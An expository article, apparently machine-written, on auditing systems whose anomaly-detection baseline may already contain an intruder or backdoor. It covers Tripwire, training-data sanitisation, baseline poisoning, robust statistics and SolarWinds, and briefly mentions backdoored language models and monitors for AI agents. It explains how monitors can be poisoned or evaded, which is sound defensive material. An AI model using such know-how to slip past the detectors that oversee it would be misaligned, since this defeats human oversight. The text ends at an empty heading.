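# Auditing a system that may already be compromised: the limits of anomaly detection and the alternatives to a clean baseline

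## Why looking for anomalies needs a clean starting point

Anomaly detection looks for intrusions in a computer system by recording how the system behaves in ordinary use, building a model from that record, and then flagging any behavior that departs from the model by more than a set amount. The record, or the model built from it, is the baseline. A baseline is clean if it dates from a time when the system was not compromised.

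Anomaly detection is appealing largely because nobody has to describe an attack in advance, but it relies on a clean record of the system's past behaviour. If an intruder was already inside a network during the weeks of recording, or the software came from its maker with a backdoor (hidden behaviour that someone built in for later use), the detection program learns to treat the intruder's or backdoor's traffic as normal. An audit that compares the system with its own history then compares one compromised state with another. This problem affects company networks, software packages and microchips, and more recently language models and AI agents (language models that run in a loop and can use tools such as mail, files or a web browser).

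### How a detector learns what is normal

The first step in building a detector is to choose what to measure, such as the number of requests that leave a network each day, the contents of certain files, or the order in which a program makes system calls. During a training period, the detector collects values and summarises them, in the simplest case as a mean and a standard deviation. Once monitoring begins, it scores each new event by its distance from the summary and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold raises the detection rate (the share of real attacks that the detector flags) but also the false alarm rate (the share of harmless events that it flags).

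Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, define an anomaly as a change in behaviour that deviates too much from baselined activity. The user decides how much is too much, for instance two standard deviations. They note that they use "baseline" here rather than "normal". A detector measures deviation from recorded behaviour, which does not establish whether that behaviour was as it should have been.

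Signature detection tools such as Snort instead compare incoming packets with patterns of known malicious activity, such as a particular worm. They miss new attacks, because someone must have seen an attack before and written a pattern for it. But a signature needs no training period, so it can match a known backdoor even if the backdoor was there before monitoring began. Anomaly detection can catch a new attack, but only if the attack was absent from the training data, or at least uncommon in it.

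Engineers also have to decide where the training data comes from. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) detected intrusions from short sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. They collected synthetic data by running a program in as many of its normal modes as possible, and live data by tracing the program while real users worked with it. Synthetic data can be collected on an isolated machine, where an intruder is unlikely to be, but it will probably leave out some things that users do, and these can cause false alarms later. A live trace captures the variety of real use, but it may also include an intruder's activity.

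### Denning's premise and its critics

The idea of looking for anomalies goes back to *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, a 1987 paper by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning. She assumed that anyone exploiting a system's vulnerabilities has to use the system abnormally, so abnormal patterns of use can reveal a security breach. Her method, designed with a single computer in mind, used audit records to build statistical profiles of its users' behaviour.

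Nineteen years later, Gates and Taylor reviewed the research built on this premise and identified nine assumptions in it about attacks, training data and daily operation. The assumption most relevant to a compromised system is that attack-free data is available. Denning never states it, but Gates and Taylor observe that her profiles require it, since they would otherwise include attacks as expected behaviour. Later designs required it explicitly. A detector called LERAD, for example, makes two passes over its data, and the first must be over traffic without attacks.

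Clean traffic is hard to get from a real network. Gates and Taylor cite logs from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for one arbitrarily chosen day, on which 138 outside machines each scanned 25,000 or more of the laboratory's addresses. Those scans made about 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of incoming connections that succeeded. Before Taylor and a colleague could train their own detector on live traffic, they had to do a great deal of screening to remove scans and probes. Many researchers instead used a simulated data set from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which was clean by design. But several attributes that vary widely on a real network varied too little in the simulation, so a detector trained on it learns a clean baseline that doesn't match real traffic.

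*Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* is a critical reading of other people's results, described in its subtitle as "a provocative discussion". Its figures for how common attacks are rely heavily on scans, which some site operators ignore as a nuisance. However, the seriousness of an attack doesn't matter for the baseline, because a detector trained on scans treats them as normal. A quiet intruder is also harder to screen out of training data than a machine that probes 25,000 targets.

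Two other findings in the same paper count against compensating for a doubtful baseline by lowering the threshold and investigating more events. First, unusual events are often innocent. In a 1990 study of one computer science department's network, the anomalies had causes such as a malfunctioning node, a new protocol and a graduate student's project, and none was malicious. Second, even a 1% false alarm rate can produce thousands of alerts a day on a busy network, and Gates and Taylor doubt that overworked administrators have time to interpret them.

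In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that machine learning is good at finding activity similar to its training data, whereas anomaly detection requires it to find activity unlike anything in that data. They also stressed the gap between reporting that an event is unusual and giving an operator a finding to act on. If the training data already contains an intruder's traffic, the ability to recognise similar activity helps the intruder, because the system has learned to treat such traffic as normal.

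### Tripwire, or the baseline in its purest form

Tripwire, a program that checks whether files have changed, uses an exact baseline rather than a statistical one, so its dependence on a clean start is especially clear. In *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*, Kim and Spafford (1993) explain that they wrote the program in response to repeated break-ins on the Internet, which left administrators struggling to find all the intruders' backdoors.

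Tripwire computes a fingerprint for each file on a list, a fixed-length number that depends on the file's whole contents. It stores the fingerprints in a database, recomputes them at intervals, and reports every file whose fingerprint or other monitored attributes no longer match. An intruder could in principle alter a file and then adjust it further until it had the old fingerprint again, which is easy if fingerprints are short. Kim and Spafford calculated that a workstation of the time could find a duplicate 16-bit fingerprint for the login program in 0.42 seconds, and a 32-bit one in four hours. They also searched for a match to a 128-bit fingerprint on 130 workstations for several weeks and found none. No accidental matches occurred at that length among 254,686 files from Purdue University and Sun Microsystems.

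The comparison therefore almost never misses a change of contents, and the value of the result depends almost entirely on the state of the system when the administrator built the database. In the recommended procedure, the administrator loads a clean copy of the operating system onto a machine with no network connection, builds the database while no other user can log in, moves the database and the Tripwire program to read-only media, and only then puts the machine into use. Red Hat's *Tripwire*, a chapter in the company's Linux manual, likewise advises taking the baseline before any intruder could have reached the machine, which in practice means before connecting it to a network.

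If an administrator installs Tripwire after a break-in, while a backdoor is still on the disk, Tripwire will record an accurate fingerprint of the backdoor as part of its baseline. Every later check will then confirm that the file is unchanged, and if someone removes the backdoor, Tripwire will report the removal as a change.

Kim and Spafford had heard of several cases in which Tripwire found intruders, some in which it exposed colleagues' unannounced changes, and at least one in which it revealed a failing disk. These reports came from satisfied users and give no detection rate. They are also very unlikely to include intruders whose files were already in Tripwire's database when it was created.

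### The argument from no difference

The point about Tripwire also holds for statistical detectors. Let P be the probability distribution of the measured quantity during the baseline period, and Q its distribution afterwards. Any detector can be described by the set A of values that raise an alarm. The designer chooses A so that P(A), the probability of an alarm while the system behaves as it did during the baseline period, is small, such as 1%. After that period, the probability of an alarm is Q(A).

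If the later data comes from the same distribution as the baseline, then Q = P, so Q(A) = P(A) for every A and the alarm rate stays at 1%. A more sophisticated model or a longer training period changes A but not this equality, so neither helps. The same holds whether a measurement is a single day's count or a month of traffic in sequence, provided that P and Q describe the same kind of measurement.

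When a baseline may already include an intruder's activity, an alarm is no evidence of that intruder, because a system with the intruder in its baseline sets off alarms exactly as often as a clean system with a clean baseline. An auditor who thought compromise 10% likely before the alarm should still think it 10% likely afterwards.

To estimate the size of the effect, suppose a network sends an average of 500 requests a day to outside addresses, with a standard deviation of 10. (The choice of 500 doesn't affect the result.) Assume that the daily counts are independent and normally distributed, and that the detector has run long enough to measure their mean and standard deviation exactly. It raises an alarm only for high counts, and a false alarm rate of 1% a day puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, at about 523 requests. An intruder then adds 20 requests a day.

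If the intruder arrives after the baseline, the mean rises to 520, which leaves the threshold only a third of a standard deviation above it. Each day then has about a 37% chance of an alarm, and the chance of at least one alarm in a week is 1 − 0.63⁷, or about 96%.

If the same intruder makes the same 20 requests but was there from the start, the detector learns a mean of 520 and sets its threshold at about 543. The chance of an alarm is then 1% each day and about 7% over a week (1 − 0.99⁷).

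Real traffic would change these numbers somewhat. Offices are quiet at weekends and busy days tend to come in runs, so seven days give fewer than seven independent chances of an alarm, and the 96% is too high. Real counts also include extreme days more often than a normal distribution predicts, which usually raises the threshold. The main conclusion doesn't depend on independent days or normally distributed counts. An intruder whose behaviour is fully in the baseline still triggers no more alarms than chance would.

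The detector can still catch a change. Suppose the intruder who was there from the start goes from 20 extra requests a day to 40. The mean moves from 520 to 540, and the daily chance of an alarm returns to 37%. If the intruder leaves instead, a detector that looks only for high counts will almost certainly raise no alarm. One that splits its 1% false-alarm rate between unusually high and unusually low counts has about a 28% chance of an alarm each day, and about 90% over a week. That alarm would mean the network had become clean, but an operator could easily mistake the drop for a fault.

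### Rare attacks, constant attacks, and systems that were never clean

"The baseline was compromised" covers situations that leave an auditor with quite different prospects.

In the mildest case, attacks are present in the baseline but rare. The argument from no difference still limits the total number of alarms, but it does not determine which events trigger them. If the intruder was active on only a few of the recorded days, those days remain unusual and trigger most of the alarms. Extending the example shows how quickly this advantage disappears. The detector fits a single normal distribution to a baseline in which the intruder was active on some share of days, then judges new days with the same 20 extra requests.

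| Share of baseline days with the intruder | Chance of an alarm on a day with the intruder | Chance of an alarm in a week of such days |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 96% |
| 5% | 26% | 88% |
| 10% | 18% | 75% |
| 25% | 6% | 34% |
| 50% | 1% | 7% |
| 100% | 1% | 7% |

The intruder's days increase both the learned mean and the learned spread, which raises the threshold. Once half the baseline days include the intruder's activity, the detector does about as badly as if all of them did. A better method might separate the days into two groups, but if the groups were the same size, there would be no statistical reason to label either one the attack.

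Some detectors are designed on the assumption that attacks are rare. They group traffic into clusters and treat the smallest as suspect, so they don't need clean data if that assumption holds. But Gates and Taylor cite a study of backbone traffic in which scanning made up a disproportionately large majority of the clusters, including many of the largest. Engineers can also try to remove attacks from the training data. One early scheme kept only connection patterns that recurred on three different days, but an intruder active on all three days would pass this filter.

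Detection is even harder when attacks run throughout the baseline, because they no longer stand out as rare. Anomaly detection can then catch only departures from the intruder's usual behavior, such as a larger theft, a move to another machine, or a second intruder with different methods. It will miss a patient attacker who keeps to a routine. The auditor may still have other material to work with, such as logs from before the break-in or a clean copy of the operating system for rebuilding the machine.

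A network that starts clean can also end up in this condition, because baselines go out of date and administrators have to renew them. Denning gave recent behaviour more weight for this reason. A rule for US military networks, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *V-251341* (2024), requires administrators to rebuild the baselines of anomaly detectors periodically. The advice is sound, since a stale baseline produces false alarms, but each renewal includes whatever is on the network by then. If the detector in the example relearned every day from the previous 30 days, the chance of catching a newly arrived intruder in the first week would fall from 96% to about 80%. After two weeks, the daily chance would be close to 1%. Tripwire's users face a simpler version of the same choice each time they accept a changed file into the database. Kim and Spafford warn against automating that step too far, because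 reviewing an update matters as much as reading a report of changes.

The hardest case is a system of which no clean version ever existed, because the compromise came with the software, the hardware or the trained model. Rebuilding the machine brings the backdoor back, and older logs show the same behaviour as newer ones. Tripwire's procedure fails here at its first step, which assumes that the supplier's copy of the operating system is clean. Kim and Spafford describe a security package from Texas A&M University that came with fingerprints of the system files of popular operating systems, so an administrator could compare a machine with what the supplier had shipped rather than with its own earlier state. That comparison can expose a file that an intruder replaced before anyone took a baseline, but not a backdoor that the supplier shipped.

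Even then, anomaly detection may still catch some backdoors. Many backdoors do nothing until a particular input or condition, the trigger, activates them. If the trigger never occurs while the detector is being trained, the backdoor does not affect the baseline, and its first activity is new behaviour that the detector may flag. This works only if the activity shows up in the quantity that the detector measures and the attacker cannot falsify the measurements. Recent designs for monitoring AI agents state the second condition explicitly. *Skynet* (2026), a proposal for detecting anomalies in the workflows of AI agents, assumes that the attacker cannot corrupt the measurements or tamper with the detector. In *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) concedes that his design offers no meaningful assurance if one adversary controls the process, every means of observing it and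 the baseline.

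## Network sensors trained on traffic that already contained attacks

Gates and Taylor complained in 2006 that detectors need attack-free training traffic, which real networks rarely supply. Two years later, in *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues accepted that the traffic would contain attacks and tried to remove them automatically. In a recording that lasts weeks, any particular attack usually occupies a short stretch. A worm, for instance, arrives in a burst, and administrators then patch or disconnect the infected machines. A model trained on a stretch without the worm should flag it. With many small models, each trained on its own stretch, the majority can therefore flag attacks that a few have wrongly learned as normal.

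### A vote among a hundred small models

The researchers recorded about 500 hours of real traffic, some four million packets, at three servers. The servers belonged to a university computer science department, according to *Towards Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection Sensors* (Ciocarlie, 2010), a doctoral thesis by the study's first author under a later surname. The server www hosted the department's home page and directories, www1 gave access to students' home pages, and lists ran the mailing lists. All three had received four kinds of real attacks on phpBB, a web forum program.

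Cretu and colleagues cut the first 300 hours into 100 slices of three hours and trained a separate model on each. They then tested every packet from the next 100 hours against all 100 models. A packet received a vote of 0 from each model that accepted it as normal and 1 from each model that flagged it, and its score was the average vote. Packets that scored above a threshold V went into a set of abnormal traffic. They trained one final model on the remaining packets and tested it on the last 100 hours.

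This works with any detector that can label a packet, and the researchers tested it with Anagram and Payl. Anagram stores the short byte sequences found in its training packets and scores a new packet by the share of its sequences that are missing from the store. Payl records how often each byte value occurs in packets of a given length and measures how far a new packet deviates from those frequencies. For comparison, the researchers also gave Anagram a set of Snort signatures for known attacks. Each cell below shows the detection rate, then the false alarm rate.

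| Sensor and training data | www1 | www | lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, raw traffic | 0% / 0.07% | 0% / 0.01% | 0% / 0.04% |
| Anagram, raw traffic plus signatures | 20% / 0.04% | 17% / 0.29% | 19% / 0.05% |
| Anagram, cleaned traffic | 100% / 0.10% | 100% / 0.34% | 100% / 0.10% |
| Payl, raw traffic | 0% / 0.84% | 40% / 6.02% | 64% / 64.14% |
| Payl, cleaned traffic | 77% / 6.64% | 61% / 10.43% | 87% / 2.40% |

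Anagram's 0% detection rate shows that a little contamination can make a detector miss every attack. Anagram checks only whether a byte sequence has occurred before, so one copy of an attack in the training data can hide every later copy. By contrast, a detector that counts daily requests loses only part of its power if an intruder was active on a few baseline days. Cretu and colleagues point out that a more sensitive setting would have added false alarms without catching any more attacks.

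The 100% detection rate covers a small set of attacks. The test traffic for www1 held 99 attack packets among 775,000, that for www 70 among 656,000, and that for lists 81 among 26,000. Nobody knew what else the traffic contained, and the researchers state that their rates apply only to the class of attacks they observed. They also injected several well-known worms, including Code Red, and the cleaned models detected all of them. However, they chose V to maximise detection, which an operator can do only by knowing which packets are attacks. Ciocarlie later set V and the slice length automatically from properties of the traffic. The slices averaged about two hours and twenty minutes, and the detectors performed about as well as the hand-tuned ones.

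False alarms still outnumber real ones. A rate of 0.10% on www1 means about 775 false alarms in 100 hours, against 99 attack packets, and on www the ratio is about 32 to 1. Cretu and colleagues propose sending flagged packets to a "shadow" server, a copy of the web server with extra instrumentation that detects when a packet takes over the program. One such tool makes a server about 44 times slower, which is too slow to handle all traffic, but if only the packets that Anagram flags go there, the average request on www1 takes about 4% longer.

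### One attack in every slice

Everything so far depends on attacks being brief. To test a long-lasting attack, the researchers put a copy of one attack packet, of the kind they call mirela, into each of the 100 slices and into the traffic that trained the final model. With V at 0.35, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to 29% on www1, 38% on www and 36% on lists. The false alarm rate stayed the same on two servers and fell slightly on www1, from 0.13% to 0.10%, so an operator watching only the false alarm rate would have had no reason to suspect anything.

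Even these figures may overstate how well the detector worked. The test traffic contained four kinds of attack, and the researchers had planted only one of them. Many of the remaining detections were probably of the other three kinds, in which case the chance of catching the planted attack was lower than 29% to 38%.

The voting rule explains the failure. Let q be the share of slices that contain the attack. The models trained on those slices accept the attack packet, and suppose that all the others flag it. With equally weighted votes the packet's score is then 1 − q. The cleaning removes the packet only if its score exceeds V, so it succeeds when

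1 − q > V, or equivalently q < 1 − V.

With 100 slices and V = 0.35, the cleaning removes an attack that appears in 64 slices, which scores 0.36, but keeps one that appears in 65, which scores 0.35. For the cleaning to work, Cretu and colleagues say, 1 − V must be larger than the greatest share of models that any one attack can poison.

The figure of 65 assumes that every unpoisoned model recognises the attack. If a fifth of them miss each attack packet, the score is 0.8 × (1 − q), and 57 slices are enough. The researchers also tried weighting each vote by the number of packets behind it, which helps an attacker who picks busy hours. Suppose half the slices carry 80% of the traffic in equal parts. An attack in 41 of those busy slices then accounts for more than 65% of the weighted vote. A single packet can poison a slice for Anagram, so an attacker would need only one packet in each of 65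 slices, spread over twelve and a half days, plus one in the traffic used for the final training.

A lower V makes the vote stricter. At V = 0.01, an attack has to be in 99 of the 100 slices to survive, but 99 models must also classify harmless traffic as normal, so rare legitimate requests become false alarms. No setting removes an attack that is in every slice, because its score is 0 and it passes even at V = 0. The argument from no difference therefore applies to comparisons between slices of the past as well as to comparisons between the past and the present.

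Attacks that keep changing their appearance are easier to catch than attacks that repeat themselves. The researchers used the program CLET to generate 2,100 versions of malicious code, each with different bytes, and put 20 into every slice and 100 into the final training traffic. Every model flagged all of the last 100, because on average 82% of their byte sequences were new, and detection afterwards was as good as if nobody had planted anything. Varying the bytes is a standard way to evade signatures, but here it exposed the attack. A backdoor that contacts its owner in the same format every hour would be harder to catch because its traffic is regular.

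### Borrowing other sites' anomalies

A persistent attack that can't be detected from one site's record might be detectable from another's. Cretu and colleagues proposed that organisations exchange models of the traffic that their own votes had removed. The same attack looks much the same at every site, but ordinary traffic differs, so models of normal traffic would be no use to another site.

The researchers compared two ways to use a neighbour's abnormal model. The quick way deletes from the local model every byte sequence that the neighbour's abnormal model also contains. The slow way goes back to the local training packets, discards those that match the neighbour's abnormal model, and trains again. The researchers poisoned one of the three servers at a time with each of the four attacks. The poisoned models detected on average 45% of attacks on www1, 52% on www and 48% on lists. Both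 methods restored detection to 100% on all three servers.

The quick method took between 14 and 26 seconds, but the false alarm rate on www rose from 0.27% to 0.71%, because some traffic that is odd at one site is ordinary at another. The slow method took between 11 and 33 minutes and did not increase false alarms. A dishonest participant could share a model that lists other people's legitimate traffic as abnormal, and the researchers left the defence against that to later work.

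These results depend on the attack having reached at least one other site and having been brief enough there for the local vote to remove it. An attack aimed at a single organisation does not appear in the neighbours' abnormal models. An attack that runs constantly at every site passes every local vote, so no abnormal model contains it and the exchange does not remove it.

Cretu and colleagues consider the second possibility unlikely, because the attacker would have to identify all the participants and attack them all during the same period. This argument is reasonable for an outsider who sends packets across the Internet, but weak for a backdoor in a product that all the participants use, because the supplier then delivers the compromise to every site without further effort by the attacker. Participants therefore gain most from the exchange if they run different software from different suppliers.

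Ciocarlie also sketches remedies that a single site could use, though she did not test them. One is to send a random sample of the training packets to the shadow server and rebuild the small models if the server detects an attack. The server detects an attack by its effect on a program, so it does not matter how often that attack has occurred before. However, it detects only the classes of attack that its instrumentation covers, and it would miss an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

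### Choosing a detector that tolerates contamination

Some detectors may need their training data cleaned less thoroughly than others. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, August 2026) compared eleven detectors on sensor data from a water-treatment plant built for security research. The researchers first trained each detector on normal operation alone, then repeated the training with recorded attack samples mixed in and labelled as normal. The added samples equalled between 1% and 10% of the size of the normal data. At 1%, that was roughly 2,800 attack samples among 277,000 normal ones.

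They scored the detectors mainly by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, and recall is another name for the detection rate. F1 is low if either rate is low, and it reaches 1 only if the detector catches every attack without a false alarm. A detector with 90% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of about 0.85.

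| Detector | How it judges a new sample | F1, clean training | F1, 1% random attack samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE | Neural network's error in reconstructing a sequence | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| LOF | Density of the data around it | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| ABOD | Angles to nearby training samples | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest training sample | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| SVM | Position relative to a learned boundary | 0.81 | at least 0.75 |
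| PCA | Fit to the main directions of variation | 0.81 | at least 0.77 |
| HBOS | Rarity of each measurement on its own | 0.77 | at least 0.76 |
| Isolation Forest | How few random cuts separate it from the rest | 0.73 | 0.73 or higher |

(The "at least" figures subtract each detector's largest loss under any kind and amount of contamination from its clean score.)

LOF, ABOD and KNN were among the five best detectors when trained on clean data, but lost more than half their F1 when attacks made up 1% of the training data. LSTM-AE, the best detector on clean data, lost about half. LOF, ABOD and KNN score a sample by its nearest neighbours in the training data, so a few attack samples there can make every similar attack seem normal. Isolation Forest builds each of its hundred trees from only 256 training samples, of which two or three would be attacks at 1% contamination. PCA summarises the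 whole data set in a few directions, which ordinary attack samples don't shift very far when they make up only 1% of the data.

The stable detectors were weaker even on clean data, where LOF missed about 14% of attacks, PCA 31% and Isolation Forest 42%. An operator who suspects that the baseline contains attacks therefore has to give up some detection for robustness, without knowing whether that robustness is needed. Detectors that tolerate random attack samples also may not tolerate samples chosen by an attacker. Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier work by Rubinstein and others in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA-based detectors.

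Two features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to a suspect system. For most of the detectors, the researchers split the recorded samples at random between training and testing, so an attack sample in the test set could be almost identical to one recorded moments earlier and injected into the training data. This probably exaggerates how much contamination would impair detection of a new attack, but it fairly represents an intruder who keeps doing the same thing. The researchers also favoured the detectors by setting the alarm threshold after each contaminated training run on separate data with correct labels for both normal operation and attacks. Someone who had such data for a real plant would already know what the attacks looked like.

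The ranking of detectors also may not carry over to other data. Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested six neural detectors on three sets of simulated network traffic with up to 12% contamination. One detector, DUAD, repeatedly groups its training data and discards the groups that vary most, to try to remove the attacks. Its F1 fell only from 91.7% to 91.5% on one data set, but from 67.5% to 43.7% on the largest and most recent one. In this study too, the researchers used labelled attacks to help set the thresholds.

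### How far an attacker can drag a baseline

Attack samples in these benchmarks were drawn at random or by a simple rule, whereas a real attacker may choose each one to do the most damage. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) calculated what such an attacker can achieve against one simple detector. The detector averages its training points to get a centroid and accepts any new point within a fixed radius of it. Each accepted point is then included in the average. To get the detector to accept a point outside that radius, the attacker sends harmless-looking points that pull the centroid towards the target.

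The attacker's best point to send lies on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target. If the detector averages over a window of n points, each such point moves the centre by 1/n of the region's radius. After i points the centre has moved by i/n radii, so the number of points needed is proportional to the distance. If the detector keeps all old data, each new point counts for less than the one before. After i points the centre has moved by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, so the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points to move it by D radii.

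With n = 1,000, a shift of three radii takes 3,000 points against the window and about 19,000 against the detector that never discards old data. A shift of five radii takes 5,000 and about 147,000. Unlimited memory is therefore much safer, but it prevents the detector from keeping up with legitimate changes. Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the stored point nearest to each new one, to keep the data varied. The attacker's progress was still linear, and with many measured quantities it was faster than under the simple window.

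These results give the attacker all the traffic. If the attacker supplies only a share ν of the points, the honest ones keep pulling the centre back. At a displacement of D radii, the average push per step is ν/n and the average pull is (1 − ν)D/n. The two balance at

D = ν/(1 − ν),

and the expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack goes on. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.05 radii on average, and one with half the traffic by a full radius. Simulations with a 5% share followed the predicted curve closely over 500,000 steps.

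The guarantee holds only if the detector keeps accepting honest traffic, because rejected points do not move the centre. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that reloads a safe earlier state if false alarms become too frequent, which requires someone to have saved one. The guarantee also depends on their assumption that the original centre was computed from attack-free data.

The same model shows what happens without that second condition. Suppose the intruder's activity lies d radii from the honest average and makes up a share ν of the initial training data. The centre then starts at νd, which leaves the intruder (1 − ν)d from it, so the detector accepts the intruder if d ≤ 1/(1 − ν). A patient attacker who starts from a clean baseline can eventually reach the same distance, because 1 + ν/(1 − ν) = 1/(1 − ν), but the detector accepts an intruder who was present from the start at that distance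 immediately. For a share of 5% the limit is only 1.05 radii, assuming the operator chose the radius independently of the initial data. If the operator instead makes the radius large enough to include all the initial data, the detector accepts the intruder at any distance.

### When most of the data is untrusted

As the attacker's share of the traffic grows, honest traffic has less influence on an average, and once honest data is in the minority the average is no longer any guide. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017) studied what can still be learned in that situation, in a paper first circulated in 2016 as *Learning from Untrusted Data*. In their model, a share α of the data comes from the true distribution. The rest can be anything, including points that an adversary chose with full knowledge of the method.

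If α is below one half, no method can guarantee a single correct answer. Suppose a third of the recorded days average 500 requests, a third 520 and a third 700, and each group looks like plausible traffic. An adversary could have invented any two of the groups, so no one can tell from the numbers alone which group is real. Charikar and colleagues therefore let the method return a short list of candidates and require only that at least one be close to the truth. The length of the list depends on α, not on the amount of data.

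They explain that this is possible because bad data that resembles the good data can shift the estimate only slightly, while bad data different enough to cause a large error forms a separate cluster and becomes another candidate on the list. This is reassuring for someone estimating an average but less so for an auditor, because a quiet intruder produces bad data that resembles the good.

Choosing the right candidate from the list requires outside information. In what the paper calls the semi-verified model, the learner also has some points that certainly come from the true distribution, and a very small number can be enough to pick a candidate. Suppose the list has been narrowed to averages of 500 and 520 requests a day, daily counts have a standard deviation of 10, and an administrator has recorded traffic on a rebuilt network that is certainly clean. Choosing the candidate closer to the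 average of the clean traffic gives the wrong answer about 16% of the time with one day of recordings, and about 2% of the time with four.

*A Data Prism* (2017) applies the model to medicine. A large database of patient records may not show who has a certain genetic mutation, but a small, fixed number of patients known to have it can be enough to learn about all patients with the mutation, provided that they are not a minuscule part of the database. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) shows that the verified sample can even be much smaller than the number of quantities measured. It also points out that the lists from earlier methods were only roughly accurate, and that using verified data only to select a candidate leaves that candidate's error in place. An error of 20 requests a day would be enough to hide the intruder in the example.

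All of this requires α to be greater than zero. If the intruder was active on every recorded day, α is zero, and the list is not guaranteed to include a description of the clean network. The administrator would then have to use the few verified days alone as the baseline.

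## SolarWinds and XZ Utils: software compromised before it was installed

Sharing models between sites, as in the scheme of Cretu and colleagues, offers little protection if a supplier delivers the same compromise to every participant. In 2020, up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers downloaded a version of Orion, the company's program for monitoring and managing networks, that contained a backdoor. The figure comes from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2022), the record of a February 2021 session. The US government attributes the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In 2024, a maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used free package for compressing data, inserted a backdoor into two releases. In both cases, the compromise arrived in an update from a source users had good reason to trust.

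### A backdoor under a valid signature

A software company signs its updates so that customers can check that a file came from the company and has not changed since it was signed. The signature does not show whether the software was tampered with before signing, which is when the SolarWinds attackers acted.

*SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped SolarWinds investigate, describes a tool that the attackers left on a build server, a machine that turns source code into the finished program. Every second, the tool checked whether Microsoft's build program was running. If it was compiling Orion, the tool compared one source file with a stored fingerprint to confirm that it was the expected version, because replacing a different version could have broken the build and led developers to investigate. The tool then swapped in a copy that contained the backdoor and restored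 the original when the build finished. To avoid attention, the attackers also suppressed any compiler warnings that their code might produce.

A developer who read the source file after the build would have found nothing wrong with it, and SolarWinds signed the compiled program as usual. Compiling the same source on a clean machine would have produced a different program, and reproducible builds are meant to expose such differences. The attackers had rehearsed in October 2019 by putting harmless code into an Orion build, as Kevin Mandia, then chief executive of the security firm FireEye, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence.

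### What a customer's baseline would have recorded

The first public analysis of the backdoor was FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). The backdoor checked the date of its own file and did nothing until the file reached a randomly chosen age of 12 to 14 days. It then began looking up addresses at irregular intervals under a domain the attackers controlled. For selected victims, the answer pointed to a server that issued commands.

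The backdoor's traffic imitated a protocol that Orion uses legitimately. The backdoor spread its reports across event records labelled "Orion", some of which were random filler. The attackers sent commands in pieces, disguised as identifiers in what looked like an ordinary configuration file. The backdoor stored its findings in Orion's own settings files.

What a customer's baseline contained therefore depended on when the customer recorded it:

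| When the customer recorded the baseline | Fingerprints of files | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | No backdoor | No backdoor traffic |
| During the waiting period | Backdoor included | No backdoor traffic |
| After the waiting period | Backdoor included | Backdoor traffic included |

A customer in the bottom row had recorded the intruder as normal on both counts. Even a baseline from before the update gave limited protection. A file checker such as Tripwire would have reported a changed file, as it does after every update, and an administrator who checked the signature would have found it valid. A network sensor could have flagged the new domain, but only about two weeks after the update, when few people would have connected the two. A short trial of the update on a test machine would also have ended before that traffic began.

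The attackers took similar care once inside a network. According to FireEye, they named their servers after the victim's own machines, connected from addresses in the victim's country, and preferred stolen credentials to malicious programs. They replaced a legitimate program with their own tool, ran it, and then restored the original. A checker that periodically recomputes fingerprints would miss this unless it ran during the swap. FireEye suggested searching for traces that were harder to avoid leaving, such as one machine logging in to many others under many different accounts, which is uncommon in ordinary business.

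### A second phone at FireEye

FireEye was one of the victims. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for 'several months' in FireEye's network* reports Mandia's Senate testimony that the intruders were in the company's network for several months but were seldom active. They were active for three hours one day, did nothing for a week, and then returned for a couple of hours on another day.

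*Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (Mandia, 2021) describes how the company discovered the intrusion. In late November 2020, an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Such registrations are common when popular new phones come out, but FireEye followed up and found that the employee had not registered a new device and that somebody else was using the account. Mandia recalls in Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia* that the intruder otherwise accessed the network just as FireEye's own staff did.

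Anomaly detection succeeded here, but the anomaly was in the login system, not in Orion. It would have appeared even if every record of Orion's behaviour had included the backdoor, because the intruder had to do something new to log in as that employee. The alert alone was weak evidence, but FireEye settled the matter by asking the employee. False alarms are much less of a burden when one person can resolve each of them in a few minutes.

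The alert also didn't show where the intruder had come from. More than 100 employees investigated, and they examined a SolarWinds server after exhausting nearly every other lead on how the attackers got in. They then decompiled the whole Orion platform (turned the finished program back into readable code) and searched it for an implant. They found the backdoor by reading code, which requires no baseline but does require rare skills and a reason to look at that product.

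Few victims could do the same. Mandia says that the organisations breached through Orion did not know until the police or a business partner told them. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, said that nobody had detected the operation before FireEye did, including the government, despite its multibillion-dollar security effort. He estimated that the attackers actually targeted a little over 100 organisations. On those figures, they left more than 99% of the downloaded copies alone, so most customers had very little to notice. Warner's account would not include any customers who saw odd traffic but found an innocent explanation for it.

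### Half a second of processor time

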